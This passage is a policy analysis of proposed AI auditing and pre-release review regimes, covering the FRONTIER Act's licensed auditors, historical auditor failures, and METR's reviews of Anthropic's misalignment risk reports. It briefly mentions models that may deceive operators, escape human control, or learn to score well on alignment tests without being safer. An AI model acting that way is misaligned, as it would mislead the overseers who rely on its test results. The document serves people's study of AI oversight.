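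The Under Secretary therefore applies the vague term "adequate" to the auditor's methods, and the auditor then applies it to the developer's safeguards. The licensing rules must include minimum requirements for assessments, which the Under Secretary could use to settle some of the questions that the bill's definition leaves open. That would make the auditor's judgment more predictable. The rules must also provide for panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks to advise on granting and revoking licences.

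### From assessment to correction

The developer must give its IVO access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer may impose security rules to protect trade secrets, but these rules must be narrow, and the IVO must describe any important limits in its report. The assessment also covers models that the developer uses only internally.

The IVO decides how often to report, subject to the six-month minimum. Each report then starts a series of deadlines.

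| Latest day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer and the Under Secretary receive the report at the same time |
| 14 | The developer tells the IVO what corrections it has made or plans to make |
| 21 | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those corrections are adequate |
| 30 | The developer sends the Under Secretary the main findings and the opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report |

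The report goes to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer would find it harder to get a finding softened before the government saw it. The developer and the IVO might still discuss drafts.

If an IVO concludes between reports that new information has invalidated an earlier favourable finding, it must file a supplemental report within seven days. The developer then has seven days to respond, and the IVO has another seven to give its opinion. This lets the IVO update its assessment when a model turns out to have unexpected abilities, but it also means that a developer cannot assume a favourable report will stand for six months.

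The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to check an IVO's findings, see whether the developer made the recommended corrections, or examine a major change in risk. The bill does not specify whether a different IVO must do the assessment. A different IVO would provide a better check, since the first would be reviewing its own work.

### Regulatory markets

The plan grew out of a proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, a company that such a system would regulate. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) argued that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and that industry bodies lack the democratic authority to decide how much risk society should accept. Under their proposal, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators that meet them. Companies must buy services from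 one of these regulators, but they can choose which one and can switch.

Hadfield and Clark wanted private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency while the government held all of them to the same outcomes. They argued that this would work only if the government had enough expertise to measure results, the threat of losing a licence was realistic, and the market was large enough for several regulators to compete.

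According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the policy writer Dean Ball later developed a version of the idea called "private governance", and the nonprofit Fathom turned it into model legislation. This spring, Connecticut enacted a pilot that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs.

The FRONTIER Act gives its auditors less power than Hadfield and Clark proposed. Their private regulators could impose requirements and collect fines, whereas an IVO can only assess, recommend and report. The outcome the bill requires is also much harder to observe. Hadfield and Clark suggested that a government could judge a private regulator of self-driving cars by its clients' accident rates. Cars have enough accidents to compare regulators this way, but even a dangerous AI model may never cause a catastrophe.

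### Two auditors with different answers

Two licensed IVOs could disagree about the same model. In the earlier example of five experts who disagreed about Model A, an IVO whose plan used the median estimate would pass the model, and one whose plan used the average would fail it. The Under Secretary might reasonably have approved both plans, since each method is defensible.

Such disagreements would probably be common at first. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Democracy and Technology, notes that researchers still struggle to build tests that measure what they are meant to measure. It also reports little agreement about the main risks and how they might arise.

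A developer that knew each IVO's methods could hire the one most likely to approve its model, which would make the outcome quite predictable for the developer. The public would learn less from a favourable report, because it could not tell whether the developer had good safeguards or had picked an auditor whose methods suited its model. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Anthropic's policy proposal calls for safeguards against developers shopping around for auditors. The bill does not restrict switching auditors, although the Under Secretary's conflict-of-interest rules might.

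### Losing a licence

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence in any of these cases:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A change compromises its independence from the AI industry.
- Technology makes its methods obsolete.
- It fails to meet its other duties under the bill.
- Models it verified fail to reach the acceptable level of risk mitigation.

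An IVO can avoid revocation in the last case if it proves that it reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections. It must also show that the model fell short because the developer did not make those corrections, not because of any flaw in the IVO's work.

Under this part of the bill, the agency has to judge models that the auditor has already judged, because whether a catastrophe occurs doesn't show whether the auditor was right. Model A passes the benefit–risk test with a 1 percent annual chance of disaster, but it could still cause one in its first year. If the annual chance were 12 percent, it should fail the test, yet it would have about a 53 percent chance of going five years without a disaster. The Under Secretary could not tell a good auditor from a lucky one without examining the models independently or ordering another assessment.

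Revocation could also hurt developers that had done nothing wrong. A very large developer can be fined for every day it lacks a licensed IVO, and the bill provides no grace period for replacing one that loses its licence. The bill also does not specify whether that IVO's earlier reports would still count. The Under Secretary could deal with both problems in the licensing rules.

### Pressure to be strict or lenient

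The threat of revocation gives an IVO a reason to be strict. An IVO can keep its licence if it warned the developer and recommended adequate corrections, and the bill has no penalty for false alarms, so it may list every weakness it can think of and propose an expensive remedy for each. Developers might then struggle to tell which recommendations mattered, and some would pay for safeguards that did little good.

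Competition for clients, however, encourages auditors to be lenient. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) discussed the Illinois law, under which developers also pay their auditors. He expected auditors there to compete to cause their customers the least trouble, and thought federal rules on licensing and conflicts of interest could prevent this. His article concerned the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, but the bill keeps the powers to make those rules.

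Which pressure wins depends partly on how many clients an IVO has. Suppose an IVO has n clients that are equally profitable, and one threatens to leave if it receives an unfavourable report. A strict report costs the IVO one client. A lenient report keeps the client but creates a probability p that the IVO will lose its licence, and with it all n clients. An IVO that cares only about money will be lenient if:

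p × n < 1

An IVO with two clients would therefore be lenient unless the risk of revocation was at least 50 percent. With ten clients, a 10 percent risk would be enough to deter it. An IVO with only one client would lose no more from revocation than from a strict report. Very few companies are large enough to need an IVO, so most IVOs would probably have few clients of this kind. Real auditors also care about their reputations and professional duties, and a client that left after a bad report would attract suspicion. The bill would have GAO, Congress's auditing office, report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs, which might reveal a problem before it became serious.

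AI Frontiers proposed replacing this arrangement with compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a model's risk would lose its own money, so it would have a direct reason to judge the risk carefully. But insurers normally cap payouts, and no ordinary policy would cover a $1 trillion disaster, so the insurer would have little reason to care about losses above its cap.

### Immunity from lawsuits

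The bill removes most of the pressure that lawsuits could put on auditors. Nobody could sue an IVO that was licensed when it assessed a model, under federal or state law, for losses from a catastrophe the model later caused. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct. The owner of a factory destroyed in the catastrophe could recover nothing from the IVO, even if its misconduct was wilful.

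Injured people would also find the exception hard to use. They would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. They could not demand the IVO's internal documents before the IVO had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. An IVO that followed the bill and the Under Secretary's rules has not committed wilful misconduct as a matter of law. Ordinary carelessness, such as overlooking a failed safety test, would therefore not make an IVO liable.

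There is a practical case for some protection, because a small auditor could not pay for even a minor share of a catastrophe, and without immunity the most capable organisations might refuse to apply. But the protection weakens a useful incentive. The bill forbids an IVO to knowingly mislead in a report but sets no fine for doing so, so the main sanction under the bill is again the loss of its licence. The immunity covers only the auditor, so the developer could still be sued. California's failed SB 813, by contrast, would have shielded developers that met a private organisation's standards, according to AI Frontiers.

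### The case for private judgment

Like the bill's other supporters, King argued that private auditors could adapt as AI changed, for example if regulators eventually needed to focus more on how customers modify and deploy models than on the models themselves. King also expected the market to attract former AI company engineers, insurance specialists and experts from government safety institutes.

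King believed that reputation and the threat of losing a licence would keep auditors honest, and argued that no developer would want an IVO known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. That is probably true, but a developer could want an auditor that was fast, competent, cheap and also lenient. Competition gives IVOs a reason to provide what clients value, but the government has to pressure them to be strict.

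Fathom, which backs the bill, praised it for holding developers and auditors to one public standard. But it also wanted the government to have the power to make companies close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe became imminent. Without that power, an IVO could report the same serious weakness every six months while the developer did little about it.

### ARI's alternative

ARI would let private auditors check compliance but never judge adequacy. Its August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, describes compliance as a technical question, answered by comparing conduct with a published document. It treats adequacy as a matter of public policy, because a judgment that one developer's safeguards are insufficient also influences what the government will require of others.

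Under the blueprint, a federal regulator would set minimum standards for safety frameworks and revise them on a fixed cycle. The regulator could change the technical requirements but could not lower the margin of safety. Government examiners would judge each framework against the current standards. Developers would have a clearer target than the FRONTIER Act's benefit–risk test gives them, provided that the regulator wrote precise standards rather than merely requiring "adequate testing".

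The FRONTIER Act would phase in private auditors, and only for compliance work. The government would approve them separately for each type of risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control, once it found that there were enough qualified auditors.

| Phase | Who examines compliance |
|---|---|
| One | The government alone |
| Two | The government and an IVO that the developer chooses |
| Three | An IVO that the developer chooses and another that the government assigns |

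Under ARI's plan, the government would keep doing some examinations even in phase three, so that its staff could check the auditors' work. A marked difference between two examinations would trigger a review, and an auditor that had acted in bad faith could lose its approval. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the government might never discover that a second IVO would have disagreed with the first.

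ARI would also change how auditors are paid. Developers would pay them through a fund run by the regulator, auditors would rotate, and no auditor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. A cap of 25 percent would require each auditor to have at least four clients. In the earlier example, that would lower the risk of revocation needed to deter leniency to 25 percent. But if only four developers needed auditors, every auditor without other business would have to work for all of them, so ARI wanted the cap to reflect the size of the market. ARI would also reduce auditors' protection from lawsuits once the government relied mainly on their work.

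Under the blueprint, if a developer and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would have to stop further development or deployment until they resolved the dispute. That would protect the public from a model with weak safeguards, but a mistaken objection from an examiner could delay a good model for months. The plan also needs a large, expert government staff from the beginning. ARI proposed dedicated funding and special powers to hire and pay specialists, and expected the government to run short of examiners' time before it ran short of expertise.

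### Whether the new office could do the work

The FRONTIER Act would need fewer officials than ARI's plan, but those officials would still have to understand auditing methods well enough to reject bad ones. The bill creates the Under Secretary's post in a single definition and provides no budget or special hiring powers for licensing. The only fees it authorises cover the cost of registering developers. King noted that the June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests AI models, and wanted Congress to fund the centre so it could supply shared testing methods, even if it had no formal role in licensing.

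The Under Secretary has 180 days to issue rules on licensing, safety frameworks and changes to models, and to set up systems for reporting incidents. The bill requires ordinary public notice and comment for its regulations, which often takes agencies more than a year, so the new office might well miss the deadline or produce rules that leave the hardest questions unanswered.

Slow licensing could keep adequacy assessments from starting, because the duty to hire an IVO would not begin until the Under Secretary had licensed one. Bullock doubted that the Commerce Department would prioritize the earlier draft's auditing system, since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. But Bullock thought the legal structure was still worth creating, because a later administration, or the same one after new evidence of danger, could use it.

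### Challenging a decision

The bill sets out a special route to court only for emergency orders. An organisation refused a licence would have to challenge the refusal under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. A court would probably apply the arbitrary-and-capricious standard to the finding that a plan was inadequate. The applicant would have a good case if the Under Secretary had approved a rival with nearly identical methods and could not explain the different treatment. An applicant that won would usually get a new decision rather than a licence. If the Under Secretary failed to answer an application, a court could order a decision once the delay became unreasonable.

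An IVO facing revocation would have somewhat more protection, because the same statute ordinarily requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to correct the problem. The agency may skip these steps if the violation was wilful or public safety requires it, and the Under Secretary might well invoke public safety if a dangerous model had passed an assessment.

A developer whose safeguards an IVO found inadequate would have no clear way to appeal. An IVO is a private body, so its opinion is probably not an agency decision that a court can review under the statute. The developer could argue in its 14-day response that the IVO was wrong, hire a different IVO, or ask the Under Secretary to order another assessment, though the Under Secretary could refuse. Even if the developer hired a new IVO, the government would still have the unfavourable report. The developer might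 be able to sue the IVO for breach of contract, because the immunity covers only losses from a catastrophe. But a court would be more likely to examine whether the IVO did the work it had promised than whether its conclusion was right.

The lack of an appeal is easier to defend as long as an IVO's finding carries no direct penalty. If the Commerce Department made these findings binding, it would probably have to let the Under Secretary review and overturn them, because under *Consumers' Research* a private body may not govern others without an agency's supervision.

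## What happened when private auditors judged safety and compliance

Regulators in other fields have relied on private auditors for decades. A randomised trial in India provides the best evidence on whether auditors report honestly when the companies they audit choose and pay them.

### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire private environmental auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that tested a different arrangement. The researchers moved a randomly chosen half of 473 factories to the new system and compared the two groups over two years.

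Under the ordinary system, an auditor visited each factory three times a year, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the factory and the regulator. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, and the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably making up some of their readings.

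The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

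Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories under the ordinary system, without having warned the auditors there that their readings might be checked. Those auditors had reported 7 percent of factories above the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found 59 percent above it. Day-to-day variation in pollution would not explain why so many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

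| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to colleges | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings, for all pollutants, that auditors reported as legal | 28.8 percentage points | 5.4 percentage points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and the same firm reported more pollution when the researchers assigned it than when a factory hired it, so the improvement was not due to better auditors.

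About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new group than in the other group. The dirtiest factories had made the largest reductions. They had the most to fear because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. It did impose such penalties, and about one factory in ten had its water or electricity cut off at least once in the year before the trial.

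Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. They argued that the changes depended on one another, because without repeat visits a factory could bribe its assigned auditor, and if factories still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business. The ordinary system already required factories to change audit firms every three years, but this did little good because the factory picked the replacement. ARI's plan for AI auditors combines rotation with a central fund and some government assignment, so it resembles the system tested in the trial more closely than the FRONTIER Act does.

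The false reports in Gujarat came from a conflict of interest and weak supervision, not from the legal test. The limit for particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and anyone with the right equipment could check a reading. A regulator could use the same remedy to check whether an AI developer's filter blocks the share of dangerous requests the developer promised it would block. The remedy would be harder to use for adequacy assessments, because a regulator could not pay a bonus for accuracy without first deciding which auditor's answer was right.

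### Outside reviewers at the FDA

The FDA has let accredited outside reviewers assess some lower-risk medical devices since the late 1990s. The manufacturer chooses and pays the reviewer, who examines the 510(k) application and recommends a decision. The FDA then has 30 days to make the final decision.

The FDA often repeated much of the outside reviewers' work. A manufacturer gains little from paying an outside reviewer if FDA staff then ask the same questions. This happened often enough that, in its 2017 agreement with industry on fees and review times, the FDA agreed to train outside reviewers better and work towards ending "routine re-review".

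The vague test probably explains much of this duplication. Deciding whether a new device is "substantially equivalent" to an older one can require judging which differences matter and what evidence would settle the question, and an outside reviewer has to predict how FDA staff would judge. Letting manufacturers choose their reviewer also creates a conflict of interest, but close supervision limits the harm. The Commerce Department would face a similar choice about whether to repeat IVOs' assessments. Repeating them would require many of the experts that private auditors were supposed to replace, but the department might otherwise miss bad assessments.

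### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had described to regulators. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body that PIP had hired, approved the company's quality system and inspected it repeatedly between 1998 and 2008 without discovering the fraud. French inspectors uncovered it in 2010.

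TÜV Rheinland announced most of its visits, so PIP had time to hide the industrial gel. The auditor also concentrated on PIP's procedures and documents. A woman who sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not buying enough of the approved gel. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act when they had evidence that a device might break the rules.

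PIP's secret substitution of another gel was clearly prohibited, without any need to interpret a vague standard. The main failure was weak supervision of PIP by TÜV Rheinland and of TÜV Rheinland by the authorities. Because PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, the inspector also had a reason not to be intrusive, though PIP deceived it too. The EU has since required notified bodies to make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer of such devices at least once every five years.

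### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees approve some designs and test results on its behalf. These employees are paid by the manufacturer, so they are less independent than an outside auditor. Boeing had about 1,500 of them, and the FAA office that oversaw them had only a few dozen staff.

One Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, but some FAA officials who needed to know did not learn of the change. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

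The House transportation committee's 2020 investigation found a conflict of interest and poor supervision. It cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39 percent of the responding Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf perceived possible "undue pressure". Later in 2020, Congress made it illegal for managers to interfere with these employees' work for the FAA.

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is much more precise than "adequate", but a numerical limit provides little protection if the company can choose a favourable assumption and nobody independent tests it. To apply the limit to MCAS, engineers had to decide how dangerous a failure would be, and Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly within seconds. US accident investigators found in 2019 that the company had not adequately considered how other cockpit alarms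 might confuse pilots.

### Inspections of company auditors

American companies that sell shares to the public hire private firms to audit their accounts. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect these firms and punish poor work.

PCAOB inspectors choose a sample of completed audits and check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to justify its opinion. They judged the evidence insufficient in 34 percent of the audits they examined in 2021, 46 percent in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. For the four largest firms, the 2024 figure was 20 percent. These figures overstate how common deficient audits are, because inspectors mostly choose audits where they expect problems. A company's accounts can be correct even if the audit was deficient.

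Part of the difficulty is that auditors must obtain "sufficient appropriate" evidence, and an inspector and an auditor may reasonably disagree about how much is enough. Companies also choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues noted that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. Supervision is stronger here than in Gujarat's ordinary system, but after two decades it has not eliminated poor work.

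Inspections are also vulnerable if the audit firm learns beforehand what will be examined. Between 2015 and 2017, people at the audit firm KPMG, some of whom had recently worked for the PCAOB, obtained secret PCAOB information about which of the firm's audits inspectors would examine. KPMG used the information to review and improve its records for those audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 it agreed to pay a $50 million fine.

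Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, used this history to criticise the FRONTIER Act, arguing that oversight would begin too late unless developers kept records as they made decisions and auditors were truly independent.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

AI companies already ask outsiders to examine their safety claims, but without a legal test of what is adequate. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report, in which it rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low". This is the risk that a model doing important work might pursue goals its developer did not intend. The previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog about cybersecurity.

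METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

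METR's conclusions would have different consequences under different legal tests:

| If the law required | Likely result on METR's findings |
|---|---|
| The current risk to be acceptable | The models might pass, because the risk was probably low |
| The safeguards to be adequate by themselves | Uncertain, because the low risk depended mainly on limited capabilities |
| The developer to prove that its models were not misaligned | The developer would fail, because its evidence was not good enough |

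The FRONTIER Act's test is closest to the first row, since it compares a model's benefits with its remaining risk. But it also requires mitigation "adequate to ensure" the result, so an auditor could reasonably ask whether the safeguards would still work if the model proved more capable than expected. If a model is safe mainly because it is weak, a favourable assessment is little evidence that its successor will be safe.

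In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February report that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research was "very low". METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence Anthropic presented. It agreed because of its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

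Some of METR's criticisms concerned plain errors. For example, in a survey of how people used the model, Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, a mistake any competent auditor could find and correct. METR also thought the survey was too small and that Anthropic had neglected the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Those criticisms are reasonable, but there is no agreed test for how large a survey must be or how much a partial speed-up should count.

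The wording of Anthropic's conclusions adds to the uncertainty. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company called severe and widespread misalignment that it had failed to detect "very unlikely". It thought its safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent a resulting catastrophe. Suppose one reader takes these phrases to mean a 1 percent chance of misalignment and a 75 percent chance that the safeguards work, while another takes them to mean 5 percent and 60 percent. If such a model would attempt serious harm, the chance that it succeeds is:

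First reader: 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.25 percent

Second reader: 0.05 × 0.40 = 2 percent

The second reader sees eight times as much risk as the first, though both accept everything Anthropic wrote. An auditor could require developers to attach numbers to such phrases. This would reveal the disagreement but not show who was right.

### Access and independence

METR's work for Anthropic also shows how much an outside assessment depends on the terms the company offers. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 without payment and published a summary of the tests in September. An auditor that takes no fee avoids one conflict of interest, but it still needs the company's permission to see confidential evidence.

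| METR's assessment | Evidence | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1's research abilities, September | Company information, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and a few of METR's own tests | Could edit the text, with METR's final approval |
| Misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto the review or redact any part, but redacted nothing |
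| AI research and development, November | The private report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so |

Auditors' access has since improved. Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reported in the Japanese press that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors have, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. TÜV Rheinland's inspectors never had comparable access to PIP.

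With more evidence, METR disagreed with Anthropic on a narrower point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Even when a developer sets a threshold in advance, there can be disagreement about whether a model has reached it.

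Outsiders could not fully check that judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. An FDA reviewer could face similar doubts about a drug, but would have legal definitions and decades of earlier decisions to consult.

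In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worried that proposals to audit AI companies were premature. Developers rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly prove or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A company can report good scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the model to do well on those tests without making it safer. Cotra wanted companies to make more of their evidence public, because researchers cannot develop safety standards from private judgments they cannot examine.

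This objection applies mostly to adequacy assessments. An auditor can already check whether a company installed the safeguards it described. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that a gap in one of the company's classifiers, programs that detect dangerous content, went unnoticed for eleven months. Regular, unannounced tests like those in Gujarat might have found it sooner.

### A proposal for frontier AI auditing

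In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed that private auditors verify developers' claims about safety and security and evaluate their conduct against their own policies, the law and industry best practices. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, its computer security and how its managers make decisions, because a model can cause harm before the public has access to it.

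Brundage and colleagues proposed four *AI Assurance Levels* to show how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What it involves | Proposed use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best current practice, with considerable reliance on information from the company | Starting point for developers of advanced models |
| AAL-2 | More access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
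| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions that the auditor accepts without checking | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

These levels would help readers interpret a favourable report. A report should count for less if the auditor read only the company's own account than if it interviewed staff, inspected records and ran its own tests. Brundage and colleagues also wanted each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. For example, a review of a model's filter might expire when the developer changes the filter or gives the model new tools.

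However, the levels measure confidence in the evidence, not safety. Even an AAL-4 audit could establish only how many dangerous requests a filter blocks, not whether that number is adequate. Auditors could compare the filter with other companies' filters, but this would not reveal the problem if every company's filter were weak.

The proposal deals more directly with conflicts of interest. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to developers, and people who moved between auditors and AI companies would have to wait before working on related matters. Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor. Brundage and colleagues also called for urgent research into payment methods that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. The Gujarat trial suggests that how auditors are paid and assigned should be central to the design, since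 disclosure alone would not stop a lenient auditor from winning more clients.

A new nonprofit body modelled on the PCAOB would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The government would approve its standards. The body could catch false reports by repeating tests without warning, but for adequacy assessments its standards would also have to specify what evidence an auditor needs and how to weigh it. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that might carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have professional experience of the problem but would also benefit from a larger market for their work.

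## Federal review of AI models before release

The federal government could test advanced models itself before release instead of relying on private auditors. Several proposals would require such tests, but they differ on whether a bad result should block release. In 2026 the Trump administration chose a voluntary review and kept the criteria secret.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

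U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. The bill would require federal testing of any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition of which systems are covered, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it in a joint resolution.

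The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing programme. Its testers would attack each system's safeguards with techniques at least as strong as those expected from real attackers, and would estimate the likelihood of an "adverse AI incident". Such incidents include loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure and attempts by a system to deceive its operators. They also include a significant erosion of civil liberties, competition or healthy labour markets, which would be very hard to predict from laboratory tests.

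Some of these definitions are very broad. Loss of control covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", so a chatbot that wrote 200 words when a user asked for 100 would arguably qualify. This breadth does little harm while the tests only gather data, but it would matter much more if Congress later used the same definition to decide which models can be released.

Developers could release a model without the department's approval as long as they took part in the programme and handed over whatever the department requested, which could include code, training data and model weights. The bill sets no standard that a model must meet, so a developer that cooperated could release a system even if the department's report described grave dangers. The ban on release does not cover a developer's internal use of its own system.

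The department might still be able to delay a release, because the bill sets no deadline for finishing the tests and does not define what taking part involves. If officials asked for more data just before a launch, the developer would have to supply it or risk a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" for this reason and expected it to become active regulation.

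The bill prepares for that step by giving the department 360 days from passage to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including standards and licensing requirements based on its test results. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Congress would gather evidence before deciding how much safety to require, but developers could not predict the later requirements.

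Testing before release would also miss some dangers. Daniel Ho of Stanford University said such testing was "important, but it is not enough", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Ho also wanted developers to report harmful incidents after release. The bill requires the department to update Congress every year but creates no permanent system for reporting incidents.

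The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* showed no further action by June 2026. A broader draft bill from Senator Blackburn's office would also create an evaluation programme for advanced AI and make participation mandatory.

### A mandatory evaluation that could not block release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already tests models before release if developers volunteer them. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed making these evaluations mandatory for the most capable models once CAISI had enough staff and equipment. CAISI would examine a model's abilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and could recommend improvements.

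CAISI could not approve or block a release. The developer would make that decision, publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded. Congress would set a deadline for each evaluation, and if CAISI missed it, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Khan (2026) analysed the plan in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan thought publicity and the threat of lawsuits could work for most risks but not for catastrophes, which a later lawsuit cannot undo. Khan acknowledged a good reason to deny CAISI a veto, since no single government office could then censor releases. But denying the veto also removes the only measure that would reliably stop a dangerous release.

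Khan's criticism of the deadline is especially strong. If CAISI can finish eight evaluations a year and developers submit twelve models, four could reach the public without a completed evaluation. A developer that expected a bad report would also gain by submitting its model when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggested giving CAISI a limited extension instead. That would make release dates slightly less predictable, but a developer could still plan for the latest possible date.

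The proposal also does not define "severe risk", the term the evaluations depend on. CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it evaluates, so Khan worried that industry would end up deciding what counts as dangerous. Khan recommended that CAISI keep the final say over its methods, publish them and have outsiders validate them. Publishing the methods would also help developers predict the results.

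Khan questioned whether private auditors were needed. With only about five leading developers, government staff might be able to assess every model, and they would not depend on those companies for fees. But the government would need secure computers for classified tests and scarce specialists, whom AI companies can pay more.

Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release a model whatever CAISI found. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed testing modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Developers would then need to know what counted as failure.

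### An FDA for AI

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, examined a similar idea in its 2024 report *Lessons from the FDA for AI*. The report emphasised the FDA's power to keep products off the market, which gives companies a strong reason to produce evidence they might not otherwise collect.

In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox Business that companies should release AI models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". *Who Must Do What Under a Mandatory Federal AI Review*, an article by the consultancy Tech Jack Solutions, pointed out that the FDA has legal authority from Congress, established kinds of evidence and a permanent scientific staff. No agency has all of these for AI. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it generally cannot create a licensing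 system for private companies without authority from Congress.

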